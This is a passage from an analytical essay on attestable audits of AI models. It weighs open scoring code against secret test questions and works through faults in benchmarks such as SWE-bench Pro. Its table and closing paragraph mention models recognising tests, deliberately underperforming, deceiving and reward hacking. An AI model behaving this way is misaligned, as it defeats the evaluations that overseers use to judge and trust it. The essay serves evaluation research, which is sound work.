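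The number of attempts matters as well. If a model solves a hacking task with probability 0.1 each time, one attempt will usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An attestation can prove that the auditor allowed one attempt. A criminal who uses the same model can keep trying.

### What open code and secret questions can fix

Supporters of attestable audits can reply that publishing the test code and keeping the questions secret removes some of these faults. This does prevent contamination if the questions are also new, but a secret copy of a well-known puzzle may still be familiar to the model.

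Open scoring code helps only if people read it. Anyone could have seen that the pyreverse test imports get_annotation, but OpenAI published its audit a year and a half after releasing the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, an outsider checked the whole set and found 15 to 24 per cent of the cases unsolvable. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* adds that a report to the project got no reply. Once someone finds a fault, the measurement and the dataset hash show which earlier scores it affects.

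Secret questions make other scoring faults harder to find. In the pyreverse problem, the description doesn't match the tests, and an outsider who saw only the general grading code would miss this. OpenAI found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro by examining models' failed attempts, which an enclave hides if it releases only a single number. An auditor can make these faults easier to find by first running the evaluation on open models, where reviewers may read everything, and by having someone independent check the secret questions. The enclave could also release a few extra totals, such as how many answers it couldn't parse, and keep encrypted transcripts for appeals.

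| Fault | Open test code | Secret questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions | No help | Prevent it if they are new and stay secret |
| Finding answers during the test | Shows what the model could reach | Help if the answers aren't online |
| Faulty scoring | Makes faults in the program easier to find | Make faults in the questions harder to find |
| Weak prompts or tools | Shows what the model had to work with | No help |
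| Recognising the test | May help a developer prepare the model | Hide the questions but not the fact that it is a test |
| Deliberate underperformance | May help a developer prepare the model | Make it harder to train for particular questions |

The last two rows need people who can study the model and compare its test results with its behaviour in use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a first step towards this. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading). Attestation can't show how well a test captures these behaviours, but it could later prove that OpenAI was still using the version Transluce had reviewed.
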